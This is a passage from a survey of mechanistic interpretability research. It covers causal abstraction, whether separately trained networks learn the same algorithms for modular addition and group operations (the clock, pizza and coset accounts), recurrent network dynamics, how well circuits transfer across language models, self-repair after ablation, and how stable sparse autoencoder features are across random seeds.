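Geiger, Harding and Icard compare this theorem to an argument in philosophy. In the 1980s and 1990s, Putnam and John Searle argued that if running a program only means having states that can be matched to the program's states, then almost any physical object runs almost any program. Many philosophers replied that the matching must also respect causes and hypothetical changes. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if the mapping is unrestricted.

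They still hold that causal abstraction is *necessary* for a network to carry out an algorithm. They also see something positive in the theorem, because it implies that whenever a network can do a task, some set of interventions would let us control it through the algorithm's variables. They think it would be hard to demand more if we wanted to explain only one precisely defined set of inputs and outputs.

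We usually want to know what a system will do with inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can say whether the two pairs are alike in this respect. If the child really does this by judging each pair and then comparing the judgments, replacing the faces with arrows should make no difference, as long as the child can tell up from down. If the child fails with arrows, we would conclude that whatever represented "these two match" was specific to faces.

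Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore propose two constraints for explanations that are meant to predict new behaviour. The algorithm should still describe the system when the inputs change. The mapping should pick out representations that are native to how the system works, because the system is unlikely to fit new inputs into categories that exist only in a researcher's contrived mapping. Rotations are a plausible choice of mapping for neural networks, whose layers also take weighted combinations of activations.

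There is some evidence that this helps. Huang and colleagues used only linear mappings to find the variables behind a task, and could then predict how well models would do on variants of it. In one task the model judged whether a price lay between two numbers, and the variants changed the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. The failure of the flexible mappings on new names is also consistent with this.

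Both constraints have limits. Some small networks represent information in clearly non-linear ways, so a search limited to rotations could miss an algorithm that the network implements. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model that represents an algorithm's variable this way, but that may partly reflect where people have looked. The term "new inputs" is also vague. Sutter and colleagues' mappings passed on new sentences but failed on new names, so the result depends on which kind of new input one tests.

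Still, the constraints make the claims much easier to test. The claim that some mapping exists under which this model follows the algorithm rules out almost nothing. With the constraints, a researcher can instead claim that a rotation found with one set of names will give the right swaps for a different set, which could easily be false and takes only an afternoon to check.

### The level as a hypothesis

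All of these tests require choosing what to look for, whether neurons, attention heads, rotated directions or the variables of an algorithm. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers tend to assume a behaviour is organised at whichever level their method gave good results. They propose treating the choice of level as a hypothesis and checking it against neighbouring levels. For example, a researcher who finds a neuron that responds to a concept should check whether the information survives in the rest of the layer without it, and one who finds a pattern across a whole layer should check whether a few neurons would be enough.

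They also warn that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing immediately, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the singing recovers. The sudden loss seems to disturb other regions that can function without it. The backup heads in GPT-2 small compensate in a similar way.

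Several interventions together can show that the original unit was the wrong one. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, mice had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in a region on each side of the brain predicted which movement the mouse would make. This activity recovered quickly after experimenters briefly silenced one side, but when they silenced both, it didn't recover before the wait ended. Each side can apparently hold the plan and restore it in the other, so an explanation of how the plan survives a disturbance has to include both sides and the connection between them.

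Their last principle is to look for what stays the same when conditions change, and then to reconsider the level accordingly. For the ten models that all answer "Mary", this could mean moving from the heads to the procedure. The principle could also be applied to the 45,543 explanations of the XOR network. A researcher could claim only what all the explanations that pass have in common, instead of trying to pick the right one.

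The proposal gives principles but no procedure, and it doesn't specify how much stability is enough. Choosing a description for stability alone can make it too coarse, because the vaguest description is usually the most stable. "It answers Mary" is true of every model that answers "Mary", but doesn't explain how any of them work. So the description also has to predict the results of interventions. "It removes the name that occurs twice" does this, because it implies that if we swap in the activations for a sentence where Mary is the repeated name, the model should answer "John".

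## Do networks trained on the same small task learn the same algorithm?

Researchers have compared separately trained networks most closely on *modular addition*. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, between 0 and n − 1, and must output the remainder after dividing a + b by n. Clocks do this with n = 12, so five hours after 10 o'clock it is 3 o'clock. The task is small enough for researchers to train hundreds of networks and check each one on every possible input. They have still disagreed about whether the networks all use the same algorithm, partly because they described the algorithms at different levels of detail.

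### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with n = 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized those pairs, but it took about 10,000 passes through the data to learn to answer the rest. (Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.) By then the network must have contained a general procedure, and Nanda and colleagues worked out from its weights what the procedure was:

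1. Put the numbers on a circle. The number x becomes the point (cos wx, sin wx), where w = 2πk/113. The *frequency* k is a whole number, and counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle k times.
2. Add the angles of a and b. The network does this by multiplying coordinates, since cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and a similar formula gives sin w(a + b).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.
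4. Do this for several frequencies and add up the scores.

This became known as the *clock* algorithm. The network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, because a single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so adding the scores across frequencies separates the two easily.

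This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance, while removing all the others instead improved it slightly.

### From addition to shuffling

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set of operations in which any two combine to make another and each has an inverse that undoes it. Another is the set of 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks handle every finite group in the same way. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each operation in a group so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. In their account, the network stores the matrices of its two inputs, multiplies them, and picks the answer whose matrix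 best fits the product. The clock algorithm is the special case in which the matrices are rotations.

Chughtai and colleagues examined networks trained on seven groups, with two architectures and four random starts for each. The networks all seemed to use this algorithm. But the algorithm can work with different sets of matrices for the same group, and networks with the same architecture and data ended up with different sets, and even different numbers of sets. Someone who had studied one network would therefore know what kind of circuit to expect in the next, but not which specific ones. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that universality holds in a weak form but not in a strong one.

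In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on shuffles of five and six cards and came to a different conclusion. They found that nearly all the neurons sorted the shuffles into sets called *cosets*. In the simplest case, a coset contains all the shuffles that move a particular card to a particular place. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a simple case where each matrix is a single number.

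Two shuffles in a row move the fifth card to first place if the first shuffle moves it to some place j and the second moves the card in place j to first place. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers. The first number is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether the first shuffle moves the fifth card to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether the second shuffle moves the card in place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 to first place. The numbers add to zero exactly when the places match. With 25 such checks, one for each pairing of card and final place, a network can identify the combined shuffle.

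Much of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits this account too. The networks' scores correlate with what multiplying matrices would give, but Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared cosets produces the same kind of correlation. They then tested their account by intervening on 128 networks. If all that matters is whether the two numbers cancel, reversing both signs should do no harm, but reversing only one should ruin accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they reversed both and fell to zero when they reversed one. The neurons normally output zero whenever their total is negative. When the researchers made them output the total's absolute value instead, so that they responded to any failure to cancel, the networks' errors became even smaller, which there is no reason to expect under the matrix account.

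Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that each account had described only part of the same structure. The weights reflect the matrices, but the matrices act on a small set of vectors, and every shuffle only rearranges that set. For four cards, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron. Sorting the shuffles by where they send one corner gives the cosets in the other account.

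Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into proofs. If we understand a network, we should be able to guarantee a minimum accuracy without trying every input. This is a much harder test than a correlation. For shuffles of five cards, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks, in a third of the time it takes to try all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

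### Averaging points

Even networks trained on modular addition can learn different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that some networks average the points for a and b on a circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, 4 + 4, 3 + 5, 2 + 6 and 1 + 7 all make 8, and the midpoints of these pairs lie on the line between 4 o'clock and 10 o'clock. The sum 9 + 11 = 20 also comes to 8 on the clock, and the midpoint of 9 and 11 lies on the same line. Each answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices, so Zhong and colleagues called this the *pizza* algorithm.

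The clock algorithm requires multiplication, which a transformer can do with its attention. After averaging, the pizza algorithm requires only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with n = 59 and varied the strength of attention, from fixed, equal weights to the usual learned ones. Most networks with weak attention appeared to use the pizza algorithm and most with strong attention the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Some networks seemed to combine the two, using the clock algorithm on some of their circles and the pizza algorithm on others.

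The pizza algorithm distinguishes answers poorly when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, which lies on every line. On a clock face of radius 1, the pairs 4 + 4, 3 + 5, 2 + 6 and 1 + 7 all make 8, but their midpoints are 1, 0.87, 0.5 and 0 from the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although they make 10. With n = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the midpoint of two numbers 29 steps apart is only 2.7% of the way from the centre to the edge. In general, the pizza's score for an answer is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|.

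Networks compensate for this weakness by using several circles, each with different pairs opposite each other. One pizza network got 32.8% of answers right with a single circle and 91.4% with three, while a clock network got every answer right with three. For each of the pizza network's three main circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

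Many networks did not clearly use the clock or the pizza algorithm. Among transformers that had learned the task, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others used lines or looping curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

By this point, universality looked doubtful even for a task as simple as modular addition. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) tried to defend it by describing the networks more coarsely. They compared the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result in arithmetic.

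If n = 91, which is 7 × 13, the theorem implies that we can add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately. To add 50 and 51, we first divide each by 7 and by 13, which leaves remainders of 1 and 11 for 50, and 2 and 12 for 51. Adding the remainders gives 1 + 2 = 3 modulo 7, and 11 + 12 = 23, which is 10 modulo 13. Of the numbers below 91 that leave 10 when divided by 13 (10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88), only 10 leaves 3 when divided by 7. It is also the remainder when we divide 50 + 51 = 101 by 91.

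These sets are cosets, and a neuron can easily respond to one. For example, with n = 91 and a frequency of 13, cos(2π × 13x/91) equals cos(2πx/7), which depends only on the remainder when we divide x by 7.

This doesn't work for a prime like 59, which has no smaller factors, so a neuron with a frequency of 17 can't treat any group of numbers as exactly equivalent. But adding 7 to x turns the neuron's angle by 7 × 17/59 of a circle, which is two full turns and 1/59 of another. The neuron therefore responds almost equally to x, x + 7 and x + 14. McCracken and colleagues call such a run an *approximate coset*. A neuron that raises the score of the right answer also raises the scores of the answers 7 above and 7 below it, but neurons with another frequency raise the scores of a different set. The network adds up the scores, and the answer that belongs to all the sets gets the highest total.

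This description covers both the clock and the pizza, because it doesn't specify how the network gets from a and b to an approximate coset. It also resembles what Stander and colleagues found for shuffles. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group use exact or approximate cosets, but they didn't test the groups between modular addition and shuffling in complexity.

Their evidence comes from transformers with fixed attention, transformers with learned attention, and multilayer perceptrons (networks of ordinary layers without attention), each with one to four layers. They assumed that each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave of the same frequency in b. To test this, they replaced the real inputs with fitted waves, and the networks still got every answer right over a wide range of training settings. The assumption worked best in first layers and in wide networks.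 In narrow networks, some neurons mixed in a second frequency, and the later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b.

### How many frequencies are enough?

A network could solve the task with a single frequency, but only just. With n = 59, the best wrong answer would score 0.994 and the right one 1. McCracken and colleagues proved how many randomly chosen frequencies are enough for a given margin. If there are m frequencies, the right answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, it beats every wrong answer by more than δm if

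m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 59 and ρ = 0.5, the second term in the numerator is zero, so the numerator is 8.16. For a margin of half the right answer's score (δ = 0.5), the denominator is 0.838 and m has to exceed 9.73, so 10 frequencies are enough. For a margin of a tenth (δ = 0.1), the denominator is 2.447 and m has to exceed 3.33, so 4 are enough.

Since n appears only inside a logarithm, much larger tasks need only a few more frequencies. A network that stored every pair in a lookup table would have a much harder time:

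| n | Frequencies enough for δ = 0.5 | Frequencies enough for δ = 0.1 | Pairs in a lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 10 | 4 | 3,481 |
| 590 | 16 | 6 | 348,100 |
| 5,900 | 21 | 8 | 34,810,000 |

### Is the shared algorithm too vague to be wrong?

One possible objection is that McCracken and colleagues loosened their description until it fitted every network. Any two algorithms match under a vague enough description, just as the clock, the pizza and the lookup table all "find the remainder of a + b". Sutter and colleagues also proved that even a precise algorithm fits every network if we allow a complicated enough mapping.

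The best reply is that this description led to a prediction that could have failed. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with values of n that ranged over several orders of magnitude and counted the frequencies each network learned. The counts fitted a logarithmic curve closely for clocks, pizzas and multilayer perceptrons. Knowing only that the networks all add would not have led to this prediction. With n = 66, which has smaller factors, the networks also preferred frequencies that give exact cosets. This is weaker support, because networks often learned only one such frequency, and their other frequencies gave only approximate cosets.

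The prediction has exceptions, because the theorem shows how many frequencies are enough, not how many a network will learn. Perceptrons with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use every available frequency (29 for n = 59). Adding learned embeddings or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. The logarithm also comes from adding up waves of random frequencies, so someone who thought the networks used only clocks could have predicted it too. The result is therefore good evidence that the networks have something specific in common, but it doesn't show that the remainder theorem is the best way to describe it.

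Whether the distinction between a clock and a pizza matters depends on what we want to explain. If both networks are fully trained, we don't need it to explain why they give the same answer. We do need it to predict which pairs of numbers will get the least confident answers, since a pizza's scores are weak for numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle, and to predict what will happen if we prune a network to a single circle. When Zhong and colleagues did this, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference between them.

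The difference also affects how far we can rely on the theorem. Its formula for the scores gives every frequency equal weight, as the clock algorithm does. In the pizza algorithm, some frequencies contribute almost nothing for a given pair of inputs, so the margin for that pair may be smaller than the theorem's guarantee.

### A second look at the clock

It now seems that the networks described as clocks may not use the clock algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) groups a network's neurons by frequency and studies the shape that each group's combined inputs trace out as a and b vary.

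If each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, the shape depends on where the waves peak. When both waves in each neuron peak at the same number, the group's inputs depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle. These sums fill a *disc*, as the pizza's midpoints do. When the peaks are unrelated, the inputs depend on each point separately, and the shape is a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut. Neurons of this kind can't produce the circle that a clock would need at this stage.

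Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs with n = 59. In three of the designs (transformers with fixed attention, transformers with learned attention, and perceptrons that add the two embeddings together), most neurons responded most strongly when a and b were nearly equal, as they would for a disc. The fourth design, perceptrons that receive the two embeddings side by side, formed a torus. They also downloaded one of the clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found that a group of its neurons formed a disc, with two directions capturing over 99% of the variation. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

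That may be slightly too strong. Zhong and colleagues measured whether a network's scores respond in the same way to small changes in a's embedding and in b's, as they should in a pizza but not in a clock. This measure still separates the two kinds of attention on average, although individual networks overlap. In networks with learned attention, a few neurons also respond directly to a + b, as they would in a clock. The two kinds of network seem to differ more in degree than in which algorithm they use.

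The disc and the torus are closely related, because adding the two points together turns a torus into a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that universality may mean networks learn either a common shape or a flattened version of it. This seems a reasonable definition, but flattening loses information, a weakness it shares with the pizza algorithm. Pairs of nearly opposite points with different answers can end up close together near the centre of the disc, although they are far apart on the torus.

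The circles themselves seem to come from the task. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) derives the arrangement of numbers that a network should learn for several kinds of modular arithmetic. In multiplication modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1 when divided by 7, and then the sequence repeats. We can therefore multiply two numbers by adding their positions in this list. The number 2 is second and 6 is third, so their product is fifth, which is 5. This matches ordinary multiplication, because 12 leaves a remainder of 5. A network can therefore put the numbers round a circle in this order and multiply in the same way as it adds. The order would look random to someone examining one network's weights, but it can be derived from the task.

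### Recurrent networks

Modular addition has an unusually neat mathematical structure, so it may not be typical. *Recurrent networks*, which neuroscientists use as models of brain circuits, provide a different test. At every time step, a recurrent network updates its internal state, a list of numbers, using the previous state and the new input. For *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 of these networks on each of three tasks. They used 30 random starts for each combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularization.

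In one task, the network had to remember whether the last signal on each of three channels was +1 or −1. A typical network stored the eight possible combinations as eight *stable fixed points*, states it stays in without new input and returns to after a small disturbance. These points were roughly the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them steered the network from one memory to another when a signal arrived.

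Maheswaranathan and colleagues drew each network as a graph, with fixed points as nodes and links showing the probability of moving between them. The graphs were very similar across all the architectures, but the geometry of the networks' states was much less similar. When they measured how well a linear transformation could line up two networks' responses to the same inputs, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function. In some cases a trained network was more similar to an untrained one of the same type than to a trained one of another type, even though only the trained networks could do the task.

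Maheswaranathan and colleagues compare this to the universality classes that contain both water and magnets, and hope that theorists can calculate the shared properties from the simplest network in each class. So far they have shown the similarity only by training many networks, without deriving which details are irrelevant. Their evidence is therefore closer to the simulations of the lobster's stomach than to the renormalization group. Some of the similarity also follows from the task, since a network needs eight stable states to hold eight memories indefinitely. They also excluded networks with an unusual number of fixed points, less than 10% of the total, from the comparison of graphs.

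Later studies have found more variety. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical training settings can reach qualitatively different solutions to the same task, although the solutions fall into a handful of classes. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks that learned to switch between rhythms through several different internal structures. Biologists call this *degeneracy*. In most runs, though, the neurons producing the theta rhythm were relatively independent of the others. A researcher who trained only one network couldn't have known which of its features would recur.

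Some of this variety has a known cause. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) analyses a simple model of networks that have to recall a stimulus. Pressure to keep the weights small leads to a solution in which the input, memory and output lie along a single direction, while pressure to keep activity low leads to one that spreads the memory over many directions and briefly amplifies it. Both kinds of network can do the task, so a researcher may not be able to tell from the answers alone which solution a network uses. But in this model, a researcher who knows which pressure was stronger during training can predict the solution without looking at the weights.

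## Do language models that behave alike use the same circuits?

Language models are harder to compare than networks trained on modular addition, because nobody can list in advance the algorithms they might use. Researchers therefore usually start with a circuit they know from one model and look for its parts in others. The best-known circuit is the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for the Mary task.

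### One task in three larger models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for the parts of this circuit in three models that each use about a billion weights per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different datasets. OLMoE has about 7 billion weights but sends each token through only 8 of the 64 "expert" blocks in each layer. All three score the right name above the wrong one in more than 99% of Xu's sentences.

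Xu sorted attention heads by where they attend:

- *Previous-token heads* attend to the token just before the current one.
- *Induction heads* attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In GPT-2 small, they work with previous-token heads to signal that a name has occurred twice.
- *S-inhibition heads*, in Xu's version, attend from the end of the sentence to the repeated name.
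- *Name movers* attend from the end of the sentence to the other name.

Xu then disabled each group by replacing its outputs with their average over the test sentences. The table shows each model's normal accuracy and how many percentage points it gained or lost.

| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
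| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |

Each model depends most on a different kind of head. As a control, Xu disabled equal numbers of randomly chosen heads in the same layers, with ten draws for each comparison. Disabling random heads lowered OLMo's score by about 7 points on average, compared with 32 for its S-inhibition heads, and lowered OLMoE's by less than 1 point, compared with 18 for its name movers. Xu doesn't report the ten draws for previous-token heads. But disabling previous-token heads doesn't impair Pythia on every task, because it had no effect on Pythia's accuracy in giving a plausible final year for a war or similar event.

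Accuracy also doesn't capture some effects. Disabling OLMoE's S-inhibition heads left its accuracy almost unchanged, but its average odds for the right name over the wrong one fell from about 50 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. In Pythia, the name movers and S-inhibition heads can apparently compensate in part for each other. Disabling both groups together lowered accuracy by 53 points, far more than disabling each group separately would suggest, and the model then gave the wrong name slightly higher odds than the right one.

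Xu also tested the models on comparing years, continuing sequences such as the days of the week, and remembering which of two people lives in which city. Xu concludes that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model have the same main kind of head "at the same effect size". The effect-size condition makes this claim very easy to satisfy. OLMo and OLMoE look alike on the city task, where both depend most on previous-token heads. Disabling those heads lowered accuracy from 79% to 47% in OLMo and from 91% to 53% in OLMoE, so each lost about 41% of its original accuracy.

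The study covers only three models, with one training run of each, so it can't show whether the differences come from the architecture, the training text or the random starting weights. If someone trained Pythia again, the new model might depend on a different kind of head.

Xu also gives the same label to heads that work differently. Xu describes OLMo's S-inhibition heads as lowering the repeated name's score directly, whereas those in GPT-2 small redirect the name movers' attention. GPT-2 small also has *negative* name movers, which attend to names as name movers do but make the model less likely to predict them. Xu's test for name movers measures only attention, so it could pick up both kinds. That might be why disabling Pythia's "name movers" made the model slightly more accurate.

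### The GPT-2 baseline

Xu reports that GPT-2 small can't do the Mary task. In Xu's test, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in only 57% of sentences, where guessing would give 50%, and the right name was its top answer in 13%. Wang and colleagues report 99.3% on the first measure, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports about 80% on the second.

The three sets of test sentences are too similar for the gap to reflect the model's ability, so Xu's figure probably comes from a fault in the set-up. The problem may be tokenization. Xu made sure that every name was a single token for the three larger models, but doesn't mention doing so for GPT-2, which splits text differently. If GPT-2 splits a name into two tokens, a test that compares single tokens may not measure its preference properly.

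This doesn't necessarily affect the results for the larger models, whose baselines look sensible. But it means Xu never tried the method on the one model whose circuit was already known. If the method had picked out the name movers in GPT-2 small, we could be more confident that the three answers differ because the models differ.

### Networks that compensate for damage

Disabling a component is not a fully direct test of what it does, because the rest of the network may then behave differently. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-weight language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

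McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's answer. The *total effect* is how much that score falls when one disables the layer and lets everything after it respond. The total effect was usually smaller, which is surprising because later layers also lose an input they relied on. When the researchers disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some later layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the loss. For example, disabling a middle layer that adds 2 points to an answer's score might lower the final score by only 0.6.

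A toy model shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that a component outputs x, which normally equals the input u, and that the final output is y = x + f, where f comes from a later component. There are two ways in which disabling the first component could have no effect on y:

- **Erasure:** f is always −x, so y is 0 whatever x is.
- **Self-repair:** f is 0 when x = u, and u otherwise, so y is always u.

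Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both cases. In the first case, the first component never affects the output, while in the second it normally produces the whole output. An experimenter who only disables that component can't distinguish the two cases.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads in GPT-2 small came from *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so its backup behaviour must have another cause. They conjecture that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with the damage.

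Self-repair makes a circuit harder to identify, but it also makes a coarser description more reliable. The description "it recalls the sport" is still true of the damaged network, even though different components now recall it.

Layers also counteract each other in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions and 0 unrelated ones. If both contributions are the same size, the second cancels a fifth of the first. That is a large effect in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions almost never have a similarity below −0.1.

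The effect develops during training. In one OLMo model it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. A feature found in one layer's output may therefore be gone a layer later. GPT-2, the model that circuit researchers know best, is one of the two families without this pattern, so findings from it may not generalize to other models.

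### Does a circuit carry over to a reworded task?

A circuit found in one model may not explain even that model's behaviour on a slightly different version of the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this in GPT-2 small, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and an 8-billion-weight Llama model. They wrote variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two, passive sentences instead of active ones, or letters instead of names. For each variant, they kept the 5% of the model's connections that mattered most and checked how well this circuit worked on the other variants.

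Their measure of a circuit's *faithfulness* compares three gaps between the scores of the right and wrong answers:

faithfulness = (circuit's gap − baseline gap) / (whole model's gap − baseline gap)

The baseline comes from running the model with its activations replaced by those from a contrasting prompt. If the right answer's score exceeds the wrong one's by 4 in the whole model and by 2 in the circuit, but falls short by 4 in the baseline, then the faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75.

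The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. Only 3 of the 21 pairs in the Mary task transferred both ways, while all 9 pairs transferred in the task of continuing a repeated sequence. In another task, the model read which object was in which box and then had to name the contents of one box. The Qwen circuit for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

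These counts exaggerate the differences somewhat. Rai and colleagues recorded a failure whenever the shortfall was larger than the noise in their measurements, so some failures may be small. Even among the pairs that failed both ways, the median overlap implies that each circuit shared about 62% of its connections with the other, compared with about 70% for pairs that transferred both ways and 5% for two random sets of the same size. The two variants therefore have most of their circuit connections in common, but the remaining differences can be enough to make a circuit explanation fail.

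High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism either. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task, the standard method returned one circuit for Llama, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But circuits found using either task alone worked very badly on the other, so the method had combined two mechanisms without any indication that it had done so. A researcher who writes a varied set of test sentences could accidentally combine mechanisms in the same way, and would then be explaining an average of several computations.

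### Agreement in twenty-nine languages

There is more evidence of sharing when one model handles the same grammar in different languages. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) examined how models make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "I walk" and "she walks", across 29 languages and five model families.

Gidi and colleagues used pairs of prompts, such as one that requires the "I" form of a verb and one that requires the "she" form. They ran the model on the first prompt but replaced one attention head's output with that head's output from the second, then measured how far this moved the model towards the "she" ending. Repeating this for every head gave a map of which heads matter in a given language. They then correlated the maps of different languages within each model.

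Languages whose verbs change with the subject had clearly similar maps, even when the languages weren't closely related. Languages without such changes, such as Chinese, had maps much less like these. English falls in between, because its regular present-tense verbs change only for "he", "she" or "it". Its map was closer to those of the other conjugating languages in exactly those cases. Because this comparison is within English, it is good evidence that the heads respond to the grammatical requirement and not to some general similarity between languages.

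The shared heads also attended to similar parts of the prompt in different languages. But the maps show only how strongly a head affects the answer, not whether it helps or hinders. The prompts also followed an artificial template that asked for the "conjugation of the verb" and gave the pronoun, so the model may do something different in ordinary sentences.

Gidi and colleagues did not compare heads between models. A single model uses the same weights for all its languages, so reusing heads may save space. Separately trained models share no weights, so saving space would not lead them to do the same job in the same place. The result therefore supports applying a circuit explanation from Spanish to Italian within one Llama model, but not from Llama to Qwen.

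Rai's and Gidi's results conflict less than they seem to. A correlation between maps can be high even if a few important heads differ, and Rai and colleagues also found large overlaps. They applied a stricter test, which was whether one variant's circuit could replace the other's.

### Features that depend on the random seed

Perhaps models share features rather than heads, which would make heads the wrong parts to compare. A sparse autoencoder is a small network used to find features. It learns a long list of directions in a model's activations, called a dictionary, and approximates each set of activations as a weighted sum of a few of these directions.

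Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched the features in each pair to maximize overall similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its match pointed in a similar enough direction. In Pythia 160M, 42% of about 33,000 features were shared, compared with 30% of about 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. Even with nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

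One of the unshared features responded to abbreviated country names in the titles of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted very well when it would be active. So a feature can be easy to describe and still be missing from another, equally legitimate dictionary. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

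All of this variation is between descriptions of *one* network, so it doesn't show whether two networks differ. Anyone comparing features across models needs it as a baseline. If two dictionaries for the same Llama model share 30% of their features, a 30% match between Llama and another model would be no evidence that the models differ.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied what the unstable features have in common. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared in the other runs, again requiring a similar direction (within about 46 degrees). About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Disabling the stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than disabling four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features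 tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation.

The unstable directions rarely recurred individually, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run. This can happen because different sets of directions can describe the same point. For example, we can reach a point one mile east and one mile north by walking a mile in each direction or by walking 1.4 miles north-east. If the activations vary within a plane, several sets of directions will describe them about equally well, and the random start may determine which set an autoencoder learns.

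Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane, to confirm that this can happen. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

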